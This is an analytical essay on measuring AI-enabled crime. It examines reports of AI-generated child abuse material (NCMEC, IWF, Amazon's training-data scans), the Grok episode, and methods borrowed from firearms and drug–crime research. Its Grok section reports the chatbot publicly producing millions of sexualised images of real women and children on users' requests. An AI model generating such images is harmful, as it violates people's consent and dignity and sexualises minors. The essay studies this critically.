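US companies must report suspected child sexual abuse material to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes the reports to police. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. If these figures counted AI-made images, the number of images would have risen more than 300-fold in two years.

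The figures count reports, not images. The reporting form has one checkbox for generative AI. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn explains that companies tick it for things as different as a newly generated image, a text request for one, and an old photograph found in a model's training data. NCMEC has since broken down the 2025 reports.

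| What the reports concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of AI training data | 1.1 million |
| Users engaging with or altering an existing abuse file through AI | 145,000 |
| Some link to AI, but too little information to say what | 133,000 |
| Users trying to generate abuse material from a file and a text request | 30,000 |
| Material that other companies found in training data | 12,000 |
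| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000 |

The rows add up to about 70,000 less than the total. Only the 7,000 reports of users generating or possessing material clearly concern finished AI-made images. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives a broader figure of 182,000, which apparently also includes reports of altered or uploaded files and of attempts, some of which may have produced nothing.

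### Amazon's million reports

In July 2025 The New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months. Amazon had filed 380,000 of them. The article ran under a headline about AI-generated abuse images flooding the internet, and a press release for a Senate bill cited the article as evidence that such material was proliferating.

A Bloomberg investigation, carried in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), traced Amazon's reports to scans of data the company had collected to train its models. The scanning software compared files with a database of known abuse material. Amazon said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated images.

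Pfefferkorn at first took this to mean that every report concerned known abuse material, but that was also wrong, because Amazon had set its software to accept loose matches. After human review, Amazon confirmed only 4,376 of its 1,098,047 training-data reports and retracted the other 99.6 percent as false positives. NCMEC's figure of 1.5 million still includes the retracted reports.

Most of the 2025 total therefore comes from one company's scanning, reported through a channel it set up in 2024, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. Reports would have surged even if nobody had made any new images that year.

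Reports still rose sharply without Amazon's. Everyone else filed about 400,000 in 2025, six times the 2024 total from all sources. Amazon's AI division also filed 30,759 reports in 2024, and if those carried the AI label, reports from everyone else rose about elevenfold. Pfefferkorn's conclusion in January 2026 that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated abuse material now looks too confident. But other companies were also checking more. A data scientist at Thorn, which makes detection tools, told Bloomberg that far more companies had begun asking for help cleaning their training data.

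### What analysts confirm

NCMEC's staff also examine files, and they labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between January 2023 and December 2025. Companies flagged just over 11,000 in the same period, although the reporting form has let them mark individual files since October 2023. Counting the tipline's reports therefore overstates the amount of AI-made imagery, while counting the companies' file labels understates it.

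The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that gets abuse imagery removed from the internet, includes a file in its published figures only after an analyst has looked at it and confirmed that it is criminal. The analyst also decides whether AI made it. The main count includes a synthetic image only if it is realistic enough to pass for a photograph, and cartoons and similar material go on a separate list. But a company's report may come from an automatic match that no person has checked.

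False alarms should be much rarer in a count like this, but analysts can miss synthetic images. According to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026), they often recognise one only because they know the victim it depicts. They used to look for an overly polished appearance, but IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that this no longer worked in 2025. That year, analysts identified 4,586 of 449,298 confirmed images as AI-generated, or 1 percent. The true share is probably higher, and if detection gets harder each year, the count will also understate growth.

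The trend depends on what is counted. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) counts AI-generated images and videos, while The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) counts reports that contained any.

| Confirmed AI material | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and videos together | About 7,040 | 8,029 | +14% |
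| Still images | About 7,030 | 4,586 | −35% |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | 265 times as many |
| Reports containing AI material | 193 | 491 | +154% |

The approximate figures for 2024 are calculated from the 14 percent rise. Headlines about videos and reports were accurate, but the number of still images fell by about a third. Offenders may have switched from still images to video as the tools improved. A few large collections could also have inflated the 2024 total, since the average report contained about 36 items in 2024 and 16 in 2025.

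Still images have since risen again. The IWF found 6,310 in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). The 40 percent in the title compares six months with twelve, so the monthly rate was nearly three times as high as in 2025 and about 80 percent higher than in 2024.

Another count comes from Report Remove, a helpline that under-18s in Britain can ask to get sexual images of themselves taken down. Since 2025 they have been able to say that an image is fake. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) records 397 reports of fake images in 2025 and 420 in the first six months of 2026. These children are better witnesses than most fraud victims, because a teenager usually knows that a picture was never taken. But they can't tell whether it was faked with AI or ordinary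 editing software, and the helpline's category includes both. Some of the growth may also come from more children learning that they can report an image as fake.

### Grok

The sharpest jump in any of these counts came from Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok posts its answers publicly from an account on X, the social network xAI owns. In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking it to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images.

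*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) draws on data from an analytics company that collects posts on X. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that date and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from then on. These totals cover images of every kind, and several groups estimated how many were sexualised.

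| Who counted | What they examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues, The New York Times | 525,000 images from 1–7 January, sorted by two AI models, with a selection checked by hand | At least 41% sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group | Random sample of 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January | 65% sexualised images of men, women or children, or about 3 million |
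| Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher | Images posted over 24 hours in early January | About 6,700 an hour |

Oh's count, published in Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026), is about 160,000 a day. The newspaper's estimate averages 200,000 a day, so the two broadly agree. The Center's figure is higher partly because it includes men and children. The Center also counted any picture of a person in swimwear as sexualised. According to Red Hot Cyber, an AI model sorted the images, and people then checked the ones of children. The Center found 101 of these in its sample and scaled that count up to an estimate of more than 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

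None of these counts measured consent. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), by the European research group AI Forensics, found that 95 percent of the posts mentioning Grok in its data were replies to someone else's post, which suggests that most users weren't editing pictures of themselves.

The episode comes closer to a natural experiment than ChatGPT's release does for fraud. The change was abrupt, and the count comes from Grok's own posts, so it doesn't depend on victims reporting. X also later restricted the feature. It limited image generation on X to paying users on 8 or 9 January, and on 15 January it said it had stopped the Grok account from making intimate images of people. The British regulator Ofcom (2026) noted this announcement but continued its investigation. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal clothing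 fell from about half in late December to under 10 percent by 13–14 January. An unrelated trend would not easily explain a rise and then a fall that each came soon after a company decision.

If Grok would otherwise have posted as many images in the later nine days as in the earlier nine, the surge accounts for (4.4 million − 0.31 million) / 4.4 million, or 93 percent, of the images it posted in the later nine. That baseline is too low, because requests for sexualised images had been growing throughout December. But if the number would have tripled anyway, the surge would still account for 79 percent.

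The cause of the surge is less clear. Red Hot Cyber dates the active launch of Grok's image editing to about 29 December, two days before Musk's post, and X's head of product reported record engagement in early January. The data can't separate the effect of the new feature from the effects of the publicity and the extra traffic. There is no comparison group, and the event was a company's choice rather than an accident.

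The count also covers only what Grok posted on X. Some users had presumably already made such images in private with other tools, and the new limits did not apply to Grok's own app and website, where AI Forensics found that Grok could make more explicit material. Nobody has published a count of private images that would show how much of the activity moved between X and private tools. The public part of the harm is harder to explain as displacement, because a private tool doesn't post the image under the victim's own photograph.

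Hughes and colleagues found that AI did little for beginners on cybercrime forums, but they cite Grok as a product that enabled harm without any specialist adaptation. Users could humiliate a stranger on X just by typing a request.

### When a site closes

Displacement is easier to see in the closure of MrDeepfakes, a large site for fake sexual videos of real people. The US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which bans publishing such material, on 28 April 2025, and the site shut a week later after losing a service provider. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro collected 48 weeks of posts from three other forums. They forecast how much fake material of real people each forum's users would have posted if the House had not passed the Act and the site had not shut. They used a synthetic control, a forecast built from data that the events should not have affected, in this case activity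 in each forum's other pornographic sections.

Posting stayed at or above the forecast on all three forums and rose well above it for long periods. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that users moved rather than stopped. There is good evidence that activity did not collapse, but weaker evidence that users moved. On one forum the rise began before the House vote. AI image tools were also improving during those months, which would increase synthetic posts but not the ordinary pornography in the forecast, so the closure may not explain all of the gap. The study also provides little evidence about enforcement, since the researchers found no sign that the forums were taking material down.

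### Adding to, replacing or encouraging other abuse

The clearest evidence that synthetic images add harm comes from cases in which the child would otherwise have had no sexual image in circulation. NCMEC knows of more than 275 identified victims of AI-generated abuse material, and in many cases the offender had direct access to the child. It has also seen blackmail cases in which a child refused to send a picture and the offender generated one. Without AI or another way to fake a picture, the offender would have had none to threaten that child with. The number of such cases is unknown. Reports of financial sextortion, in which offenders demand money, rose by 37 percent in 2025 to 137 a day, but that count includes cases with real images.

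Report totals show no sign that synthetic images are replacing recordings of real abuse among people who look for such material. The IWF's confirmed reports of all kinds rose from 291,730 in 2024 to 312,030 in 2025, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). Reports containing AI material made up only about 300 of the extra 20,300. This is weak evidence against replacement, because AI material is still a small part of what analysts find. If every AI-generated still image in 2025 had replaced a real one, the number of real images would have been only about 1 percent lower, too little to notice. Replacement would also not end the harm to existing victims, since offenders use AI to make new images of children whose abuse is already on record.

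The IWF takes the opposite view, that AI material feeds sexual interest in children and raises the risk that viewers will abuse a child in person. A deputy director of Britain's National Crime Agency says it "fuels and escalates offending". Both organisations see a lot of offenders' behaviour, and the claim may well be right, but neither gives figures that isolate the effect of viewing. People who seek out such images probably differ from everyone else before they see any, so a high rate of contact abuse among them wouldn't show that the images caused it. Arrest data would add another selection bias, because police have more reason to search the devices of someone they already suspect of abusing a child.

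## Firearms: does the tool change the amount of crime or only its form

Americans have argued for decades about whether guns increase the number of killings, and this debate is the closest older parallel to the question of whether AI increases fraud. One side believes that guns make attacks deadlier, which criminologists call the instrumentality effect. The other believes that the attacker's intent decides whether the victim dies, so removing guns would mostly lead to displacement, meaning that attackers would kill by other means.

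After studying homicides in Philadelphia, the criminologist Marvin Wolfgang argued in 1958 that guns mainly changed the form of homicide, not the amount. He said that to measure the effect of guns, researchers would have to know how many shootings would have been stabbings or beatings if no gun had been available. Nobody had that information, but he thought most offenders would have picked another weapon and killed anyway.

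### Guns, knives and intent

Zimring (1968), in *Is Gun Control Likely To Reduce Violent Killings?*, compared gun and knife attacks recorded by the Chicago police.

| Chicago, 1965–67 | Non-fatal attacks | Deaths | Deaths per 100 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knives | 16,127 | 391 | 2.4 |
| Guns | 5,583 | 777 | 12.2 |

A gun attack was about five times as likely to kill as a knife attack. If the gun attackers had used knives instead, and had been no deadlier than other knife attackers, they would have caused about 150 deaths rather than 777. Total deaths from the two weapons would have been 54 percent lower.

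That calculation fails if people determined to kill choose guns, just as comparing gangs that buy AI tools with gangs that don't fails if the bigger gangs buy them. Zimring looked for signs of intent in four weeks of police files. Attackers wounded a vital area in 70 percent of knife attacks and 56 percent of gun attacks, so the knife users seemed at least as serious. Guns were still two and a half times as deadly when Zimring counted every gun attack as serious but only those knife attacks that left a deep wound in a vital area, an assumption that strongly favoured the view that intent explains the difference.

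Wound location is only a rough guide to intent, especially with guns, because shooters miss. But most of the killings grew out of quarrels, and 70 percent of the people shot dead had only one wound, which suggests that many of the killers stopped firing when they could have continued. Zimring concluded that removing guns would have a "quite substantial" effect on homicide but declined to estimate its size.

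The criminologist Gary Kleck objected that a gun can also affect whether an attack happens. Kleck and McElrath (1991), in *Effects of Weaponry on Human Violence*, divided violent encounters into three stages: whether a threat becomes an attack, whether the attack injures someone and whether the injury kills. They found that deadly weapons made an attack less likely, perhaps because victims give in. Suppose 20 of every 100 gun threats lead to an attack, compared with 40 of every 100 knife threats. If gun attacks are five times as deadly as knife attacks, a gun threat is then only two and a half times as likely to end in death. But later interviews with offenders suggested that weapons made attacks more likely.

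Braga and Cook (2018), in *The Association of Firearm Caliber With Likelihood of Death From Gunshot Injury*, found a better way to separate the weapon's effect from the shooter's intent. They compared shootings in Boston by caliber, roughly the width of the bullet. Among the 367 shootings from 2010 to 2014 with a known caliber, caliber was unrelated to the motive, the number of shots or the number and location of wounds, so the guns looked almost randomly assigned. Yet the odds of death were 2.3 times as high with medium-caliber guns as with small ones, and 4.5 times as high with large ones. Braga and Cook estimated that if every shooter had used a small-caliber gun, gun homicides would have fallen by 39.5 percent.

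Those estimates adjust for the victim's characteristics, the location and the police district. The raw counts give lower odds ratios, about 1.5 and 3.0. This is slightly odd, because adjustment should change little if caliber is close to random. Applying the raw counts to all the shootings the police knew about would give a fall in homicides of roughly a third, which is still a large effect and hard to explain by intent alone.

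Experts still disagree about displacement. RAND, an American research organisation, asked gun policy specialists what share of the would-be victims would be killed by other means if a policy prevented some gun homicides. According to Braga and Cook, the typical answer was 90 percent among specialists who favoured permissive laws and 20 percent among those who favoured restrictive laws.

### A proxy for gun ownership

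To test whether places with more guns have more killings, researchers need to know how many people own guns. The United States has no national register, and the National Academies' *Firearms and Violence* gives only a broad range for the number of guns, such as 130 to 170 million in 1988. National surveys of gun ownership include too few people in any one county to estimate ownership there.

Cook and Ludwig (2006), in *The social costs of gun ownership*, used the share of suicides committed with a gun as a proxy for household gun ownership, which nobody can observe directly. This share is higher where more homes have guns, and officials record the method of suicide whether or not anyone is studying crime.

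They checked the proxy against the General Social Survey, which asks Americans directly about guns. Across nine regions and 14 survey years, the suicide share rose and fell with reported ownership. The number of subscriptions to the magazine *Guns & Ammo*, which an earlier study had used, was a worse proxy. Nationally, the correlation between the suicide share and reported handgun ownership was 0.635. Because the survey has sampling error, even a perfect proxy would have had an average correlation of only 0.664 with it, according to simulations. *A Panel-based Proxy for Gun Prevalence in the US* (Cerqueira, Coelho and colleagues, 2019) describes a consensus that the suicide share is the best proxy available.

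Cook and Ludwig then followed the 200 largest counties from 1980 to 1999, using the share of suicides committed with a gun as a proxy for gun ownership. They compared each county's homicide rate with the previous year's share, because people may buy guns in response to crime. They estimated that a 10 percent rise in gun ownership led to 1 to 3 percent more homicides. At average rates, the lower figure means about one extra homicide a year for every 10,000 additional households with a handgun.

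Two further results make this more convincing. Gun homicides rose with gun ownership, but other homicides did not fall significantly. They would have fallen if killers had only been switching weapons. The proxy for ownership also didn't predict car thefts, deaths from falls or other outcomes that guns should hardly affect.

The estimate is still uncertain. When Cook and Ludwig allowed each county to follow its own long-term trend, the effect roughly halved and was no longer statistically significant. RAND's essay *The Relationship between Firearm Prevalence and Violent Crime* (2018) found it unclear whether guns cause the extra violence that studies like this find or violence leads people to buy guns.

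The proxy is also noisy in small places. In a county with 50 suicides a year, chance alone gives the suicide share a standard error of about seven percentage points. Random error like this makes an effect look smaller than it is. Averaging the proxy over two years raised the estimated effect of a 10 percent rise in ownership from about 0.9 to 1.5 percent.

A similar proxy for offenders' use of AI would have to come from records that exist whether or not a victim suspects AI. It should be a share rather than a count, because a count of suspicious emails rises whenever fraud does. Researchers would also need to check it against a direct measure, such as a random audit of fraud cases.

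One candidate is the AI-written share of ordinary advertising spam in each language. Languages would make better units than counties, because scammers often live far from their victims. But Hao and colleagues found AI much more often in spam than in business email compromise messages, so researchers would have to show that the AI-written shares of the two at least rise and fall together. They would also have far fewer languages to compare than the gun study's 200 counties.

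### Right-to-carry laws

Right-to-carry laws make it easier to carry a hidden gun in public. Most early ones were "shall-issue" laws, which require officials to give a permit to anyone who meets basic criteria. According to the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, only five states gave people this right at the start of the 1980s, but many more followed. Supporters argued that criminals would fear meeting armed victims, while opponents expected more people to misuse guns.

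In 1997 the economists John Lott and David Mustard used data on US counties from 1977 to 1992 to estimate that shall-issue concealed-carry laws cut murders by about 8 percent, rapes by 5 percent and aggravated assaults by 7 percent. Other researchers used similar data and got different answers. *Easiness of Legal Access to Concealed Firearm Permits and Homicide Rates*, a study of all 50 states from 1991 to 2015, estimated that the laws were associated with 6.5 percent more homicides. Of the ten earlier national studies it lists, two found a fall in homicides, two found a rise and six found no clear effect.

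The answer changes with reasonable choices about which years, places and control variables to include, which is called model dependence. One likely cause was the crack cocaine epidemic, which hit big cities hard in the late 1980s. Many of those cities were in states without the new laws. In this invented example, the laws have no effect.

| Violent crimes per 100,000 people | Before the laws | Peak of the epidemic | Ten years later |
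|---|---|---|---|
| States that pass the law | 400 | 440 | 418 |
| States that don't | 800 | 960 | 768 |

A researcher whose data end at the peak would find that crime rose by 10 percent in the first group and 20 percent in the second, and might conclude that the laws cut crime by about 8 percent. With ten more years of data, the same comparison would suggest that the laws raised crime by about 9 percent.

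The National Research Council, which advises the US government, reviewed the evidence on right-to-carry laws in 2004. Its committee extended the data to 2000 and found that the estimates changed a great deal with the choice of years and control variables. It concluded that the evidence could not show whether the laws raised or lowered crime. One member, James Q. Wilson, dissented and argued that the finding of fewer murders had held up.

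Donohue, Aneja and Weber (2019) used data up to 2014 and synthetic controls drawn from other states with a similar history of crime. They estimated that ten years after a state passed a right-to-carry law, violent crime was 13 to 15 percent higher than it would have been without the law. Matching on earlier crime reduces the problem in the invented example, but it can't rule out later events that affected only some states.

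RAND, which reviews research on gun laws, changed its rating of the evidence on shall-issue concealed-carry laws as studies accumulated. In *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023), RAND gave its highest rating, "supportive", to the evidence that these laws increase firearm violence. The fifth edition of its review, published in January 2026, covers 207 studies, up from 67 in the first (RAND, 2026). It gives the same rating to evidence that the laws increase total homicides, firearm homicides and violent crime, according to *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026).

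The rating describes the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect. The studies behind it are not independent, because they mostly analyse the same states and years. Still, the evidence has clearly shifted against Lott and Mustard.

More than 20 states have dropped the permit requirement since 2015, according to *Jumping the Gun* (2026), which estimates that violent crime then rose by 7 percent. The Rockefeller Institute's *Guns in Public* notes that most earlier research treated permitless carry and shall-issue laws as one policy, which limits what we can learn from it about the newer laws. Research on AI and fraud has the same problem on a shorter timescale, because offenders may have moved to much better models by the time a study comes out.

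Gun researchers knew the date each state changed its law, and they still took about 25 years to get from Lott and Mustard's result to RAND's highest rating. Researchers studying AI have no such dates, so a single regression showing that AI raised or lowered fraud would deserve little confidence. They could at least publish the results of every reasonable model. They could also test their methods on simulated data where the effect is known, as RAND did for gun laws.

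### What gun traces can show

When police recover a gun, they can ask ATF, the federal firearms bureau, to trace it. ATF uses the serial number to follow the gun from the manufacturer to the dealer to the first buyer. The trace usually ends there, so it may not show how the gun got from that buyer to an offender.

Traced guns are not a random sample of the guns that criminals use. Police never recover many of those guns, and some of the guns they do recover were lost or illegally owned rather than used in an attack. Police forces also differ in which guns they trace. If a city starts tracing every gun it recovers instead of half of them, its traces double without any change in crime. Tracing every recovered gun removes the bias caused by police choosing which guns to trace, but it can't correct for guns that police never find.

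Traces are more useful for finding suppliers. ATF found that about 1 percent of licensed dealers accounted for more than half of the guns it traced in 1998. This is partly because those dealers sold more guns, but investigators can still use the pattern to decide where to look. A short time between a gun's first sale and its recovery can also point to trafficking. Finding suppliers matters because, as Cook (2018) argues in *Gun Markets*, stopping the transactions that arm dangerous offenders would quickly reduce gun violence.

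The cases that AI companies publish could help in the same way, for example by showing that several gangs bought the same translation software or got their accounts from the same seller. To trace a scam message to an AI service, investigators would need something like a serial number, such as a hidden watermark or a record of the text the service produced. Text that a gang generates on its own computers may have neither.

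### How many people use guns in self-defence

In 1995 Kleck and Marc Gertz published a telephone survey of nearly 5,000 adults. About 1.3 percent said they had used a gun to defend themselves in the past year, which implied about 2.5 million defensive uses a year nationwide. Estimates from the government's National Crime Victimization Survey were closer to 100,000.

The government survey probably misses some cases. NRA-ILA (1999), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, objected that interviewers ask about self-protection only after people say they were victims of a crime. Someone who scared off a prowler may not think of the incident as a crime. Others may not want to tell a government interviewer about a gun they carried illegally.

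The public health researcher David Hemenway argued in 1997 that false positives could explain most of the gap. Suppose that 5 people in a sample of 5,000 used a gun in self-defence. If only 1.2 percent of the other 4,995 wrongly say they did, they add 60 cases. The survey then finds 65 cases, or 1.3 percent of the sample, and more than nine in ten of them are false. Some real users may also keep quiet, but that can remove at most five cases from the count. This is an extreme form of the misclassification problem in victim surveys.

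Kleck and Gertz replied that Hemenway had no new evidence that so many people gave false answers. That was fair, since nobody had measured the error rate. But Hemenway also compared their results with other data. Their survey implied that people used guns against burglars about 845,000 times a year. Victimization surveys suggested that someone was definitely at home in only about 1.3 million burglaries, and about 42 percent of households had guns. Even if every gun-owning household in those burglaries had used its gun, there would have been only about 550,000 cases. The true number of defensive uses is uncertain, but 2.5 million seems much too high.

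A survey about AI scams could easily go wrong in the same way. The 57 respondents who told Gallup that a scam involved AI were 1.1 percent of its sample, close to the 1.3 percent in the gun survey. Gallup limited the problem by asking about AI only after people had reported a scam. If it had asked all 5,173 people whether an AI scam had cost them money, a false-positive rate of 1 percent would have produced about 50 "yes" answers even if there had been no such scams. Researchers could check the results as Hemenway did, for example by asking whether the implied number of cloned-voice scams exceeds the number of all impersonation calls.

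### What carries over to AI

Researchers know far more about how often offenders use guns than about how often they use AI. Victims usually see the gun, police can recover it, and a shooting leaves wounds and bullets. In 1966 the Chicago police failed to identify the weapon in only 1 percent of homicides. About 90 percent of shootings in which someone is hit reach the police, compared with half or fewer of most other crimes, according to *Situational and Victim Correlates of Increased Case Fatality Rates* (Brantingham, Quintana-Navarrete and colleagues, 2024). Gun researchers therefore had a good value of p for the attributable fraction and could concentrate on R, whereas neither is known for AI-assisted fraud.

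Zimring could also calculate deaths per attack because the police recorded many attacks that didn't kill. Most failed scams leave no police record, since people delete the message or hang up. To calculate a comparable figure for fraud, researchers would need to know how many people a gang contacted with and without AI, and only the gang, or perhaps a messaging platform, would have those numbers.

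Even a reliable rate of deaths per attack can change for reasons unrelated to the weapon. Brantingham and colleagues found that the chance of dying after being shot in Los Angeles rose by about 1.5 percent a year between 2005 and 2021. When they accounted for the rising age of victims, the yearly increase fell to 0.6 percent. Similarly, if scammers turn to older or richer victims just as they adopt AI, the average loss could rise without AI making any scam more persuasive.

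Right-to-carry laws affect potential victims as well as offenders, so studies of them estimate the combined effect of deterrence and misuse rather than marginal uplift. The closest equivalent for AI would be its effect on fraud when scammers, banks and the public all have it. AI could reduce fraud overall even if marginal uplift were large.

The caliber study may be the best design to copy. If an AI company released a new model to a random group of users first, it could compare how many victims paid scammers who had the new model with how many paid scammers who still had the old one. Random assignment would make this comparison stronger than the one in Boston, where shooters chose their own guns. But it would show only how much a better model helps scammers, not how much they gain from having AI at all. The Boston study had the same limit, because it compared larger-caliber guns with smaller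 ones and could not measure what would have happened with knives.

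## Drugs: separating a substance's effect from the crime around it

Police can usually tell that a killer used a gun. It is much harder to find out whether an offender had taken drugs, and harder still to know whether the crime would have happened without them. Researchers therefore don't know how many crimes involve drugs or how many are caused by them, and they have spent forty years looking for ways to find out. The same two numbers are missing for AI and fraud.

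### Three causes under one label

*The Drugs/Violence Nexus* (Goldstein, 1985) divides drug-related violence into three types. Psychopharmacological violence comes from a drug's effects on the person who takes it, or from withdrawal. Economic-compulsive violence happens when someone commits a violent crime, such as robbery, to pay for drugs. Systemic violence comes from the illegal market, where dealers fight over territory, punish people who owe them money and kill informers. One crime can belong to all three types, as when a heroin user drinks for courage and then robs a dealer to pay for the next dose.

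Official records rarely showed which type a crime was. Goldstein had interviewed people who were attacked over a drug debt or a bad deal. Those who had to explain the attack to the police all said that someone had robbed them, and none mentioned drugs.

In *Crack and Homicide in New York City, 1988*, Goldstein, Brownstein and colleagues (1989) applied the division to 414 homicides in selected precincts, near the height of the epidemic of crack, a smokable form of cocaine. Detectives filled in a form about drugs for each case, and the researchers then interviewed them about their answers. The team kept the answers from before and after the interviews, so readers can see how much they changed.

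| Main cause | Detectives' forms alone | After interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of a drug | 19 | 31 |
| Crime to pay for drugs | 50 | 8 |
| The illegal market | 62 | 162 |
| More than one of these | 16 | 17 |
| Other drug-related | 30 | 0 |
| Total | 177 | 218 |

The detectives' own classifications seemed to confirm the popular image of the addict who kills for drug money. After the interviews, such killings made up less than 4 percent of the drug-related homicides, and the illegal market accounted for about three quarters. The interviewers had designed the categories and may have steered some answers, but the detectives agreed to every change. Many had not thought the questions mattered. When a researcher asked one sergeant which drug was involved in a killing, he replied, "What's the address?" He apparently assumed that the drug depended on the neighbourhood.

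Crack was the main drug in 118 of the 218 drug-related homicides. But according to *Crack and Homicide in New York City* (1997), only five of the killings caused by a drug's effects involved crack, and most of the others involved alcohol. Nearly all the crack-related killings therefore had some other cause, though someone who knew only that crack was the main drug in more than half of the cases could easily have concluded that it made people murderous.

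The counterfactual is different for each cause. A treatment that stopped drugs from making people violent could have prevented some of the 31 deaths in the first row. Cheaper drugs might have prevented some of the eight in the second, and a legal market some of the 162 in the third. Even these numbers are probably too high. Goldstein later suggested in *The relationship between drugs and violence in the United States of America* that much systemic violence is about saving face. For example, a dealer who shoots someone for cheating him on a sale might also have shot someone for cheating at cards.

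The label "AI-related fraud" can cover a similar mix of cases. A complaint might get the label because a cloned voice deceived the victim, because the scammer was selling a fake AI trading program, or because a thief broke into a company's account to use its AI service for free. Only the first clearly involves an offender using AI to deceive someone.

The New York research also shows that a trend can depend on how the data are collected. *Drugs and Homicide in New York State* (Brownstein and Goldstein, 1988) used existing police records to classify about 25 percent of the city's 1984 homicides as drug-related. The later study's figure for 1988 was 53 percent. Crack spread between those years, so some of the increase was probably real. But the detectives' forms alone put the 1988 figure at 41 percent, so the interviews account for 12 of the 28 percentage points. The form may account for more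 of the increase, because the 1984 records were never meant to show whether drugs were involved. The precincts in the later study were also not a random sample of the city.

MacCoun, Kilmer and Reuter (2003), in *Toward a Drugs and Crime Research Agenda for the 21st Century*, objected that researchers had assumed Goldstein's three types of drug-related violence and seldom tested them. They recommended recording the features of each case separately, such as toxicology results for the offender and victim and what witnesses saw, then looking for patterns. For fraud, that would mean replacing a single AI checkbox with separate entries for a cloned voice, a translated chat or an investment advertised as using AI.

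### Testing what offenders hide

Offenders have good reasons to lie about drugs, so from 1987 the US government paid for urine tests of people the police had just arrested. The first programme, Drug Use Forecasting, covered 23 sites but did not use representative samples. Its successor, the Arrestee Drug Abuse Monitoring programme (ADAM), began in 1998 and used representative samples at about 35 sites. A smaller version ran at ten sites from 2007, and its last data are from 2013. According to NIJ, the Justice Department's research agency, ADAM interviewers asked about drug use in the previous three days because the urine test covered roughly that period. They could then compare each person's answer with the test result.

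In research on arrestees in the 1990s, typically only about half of those who tested positive for cocaine admitted recent use, though people were more open about marijuana. If 40 percent of arrestees had recently used cocaine and half of them denied it, a survey without urine tests would put the figure at 20 percent. It would also show a false increase in use if arrestees became more honest.

In the final year, the share of tested men who were positive for at least one drug ranged from 63 percent in Atlanta to 83 percent in Chicago and Sacramento (Hunt, Chapman and colleagues, 2014, *ADAM II 2013 Annual Report*). The Office of National Drug Control Policy described the previous year's results, when it released them, as "confirming the nexus between drug use and crime".

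The tests confirm that many arrestees use drugs, but they are weak evidence that drug use caused the crimes. Someone who smoked marijuana on Saturday can test positive after stealing a car on Tuesday, long after the effects have worn off. Some of the men were under arrest for possessing the drug that the test found. Poverty or a reckless temperament can lead a person to both drugs and crime, and police may more easily catch people who are intoxicated or whom they already know as users.

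Later evidence on people who have been arrested or jailed is mixed. MacCoun and colleagues cite a study that followed men for six years after their release from jail and found that drug dependence did not predict later violent crime. Because all of the men had already been in jail, the study can't show whether drugs had helped to put them there. MacCoun and colleagues also looked at arrestees' answers when interviewers asked, starting in 1995, whether they had needed drugs or alcohol at the time of the offence. Fourteen percent of people arrested for crimes that bring in money said yes, compared with 10 percent of people arrested for other crimes. If needing drugs were a major reason for stealing, the gap should be wider, unless many thieves were unwilling to admit it.

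### A urine test for AI

The nearest equivalent for fraud would be a standard examination of the phones and computers that police seize from suspects. Police would have to choose the devices at random from all their fraud cases, because examining only those from suspected AI scams would inflate the estimate of AI use. Before the examination, an interviewer would ask each suspect which tools they had used, as ADAM's interviewers asked about drugs.

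Examiners would search every device the same way, over a fixed period such as the 30 days before the offence. They would look for chatbot accounts, voice-cloning software, downloaded models, payments to AI vendors and generated files. They would record a fraud as AI-involved only if they could connect one of these to something the victim received or to work on that fraud. A chatbot app alone would not show that AI was involved, since many people have one, just as a positive marijuana test may only reflect use days before an offence.

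A comparison group would show how little can be learned from chatbot use on fraud suspects' phones alone. Suppose examiners found recent chatbot use on 70 percent of fraud suspects' phones and on 60 percent of phones from shoplifting suspects of the same age. Most of the chatbot use among the fraud suspects would then reflect ordinary use. The programmes that tested arrestees' urine for drugs had no comparison group of people the police hadn't arrested, which is one reason their results were so easy to over-interpret.

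The device test would have weaknesses that the urine test lacks. The body breaks drugs down at a fairly predictable rate, but an offender can delete a chat history in seconds or keep it on a server abroad. The suspects would also be a biased sample, because police in a victim's country are more likely to arrest the owner of a mule account than the person who wrote the messages from a compound in Myanmar.

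### From prisoners' answers to national fractions

Governments wanted to know how much crime drugs caused, partly to estimate what drug abuse cost the country. American cost studies needed a drug-attributable fraction for each type of crime, and for theft and robbery they relied largely on prisoners' own explanations. In surveys from 1991 that MacCoun and colleagues cite, 27 percent of inmates serving time for robbery and 30 to 32 percent of those serving time for burglary said they had committed the crime to get money for drugs. An economist who accepted those answers would attribute 27 percent of robberies to drugs. These fractions mattered because crime and criminal justice made up 60 percent of the total economic cost of drug abuse in one 1998 estimate.

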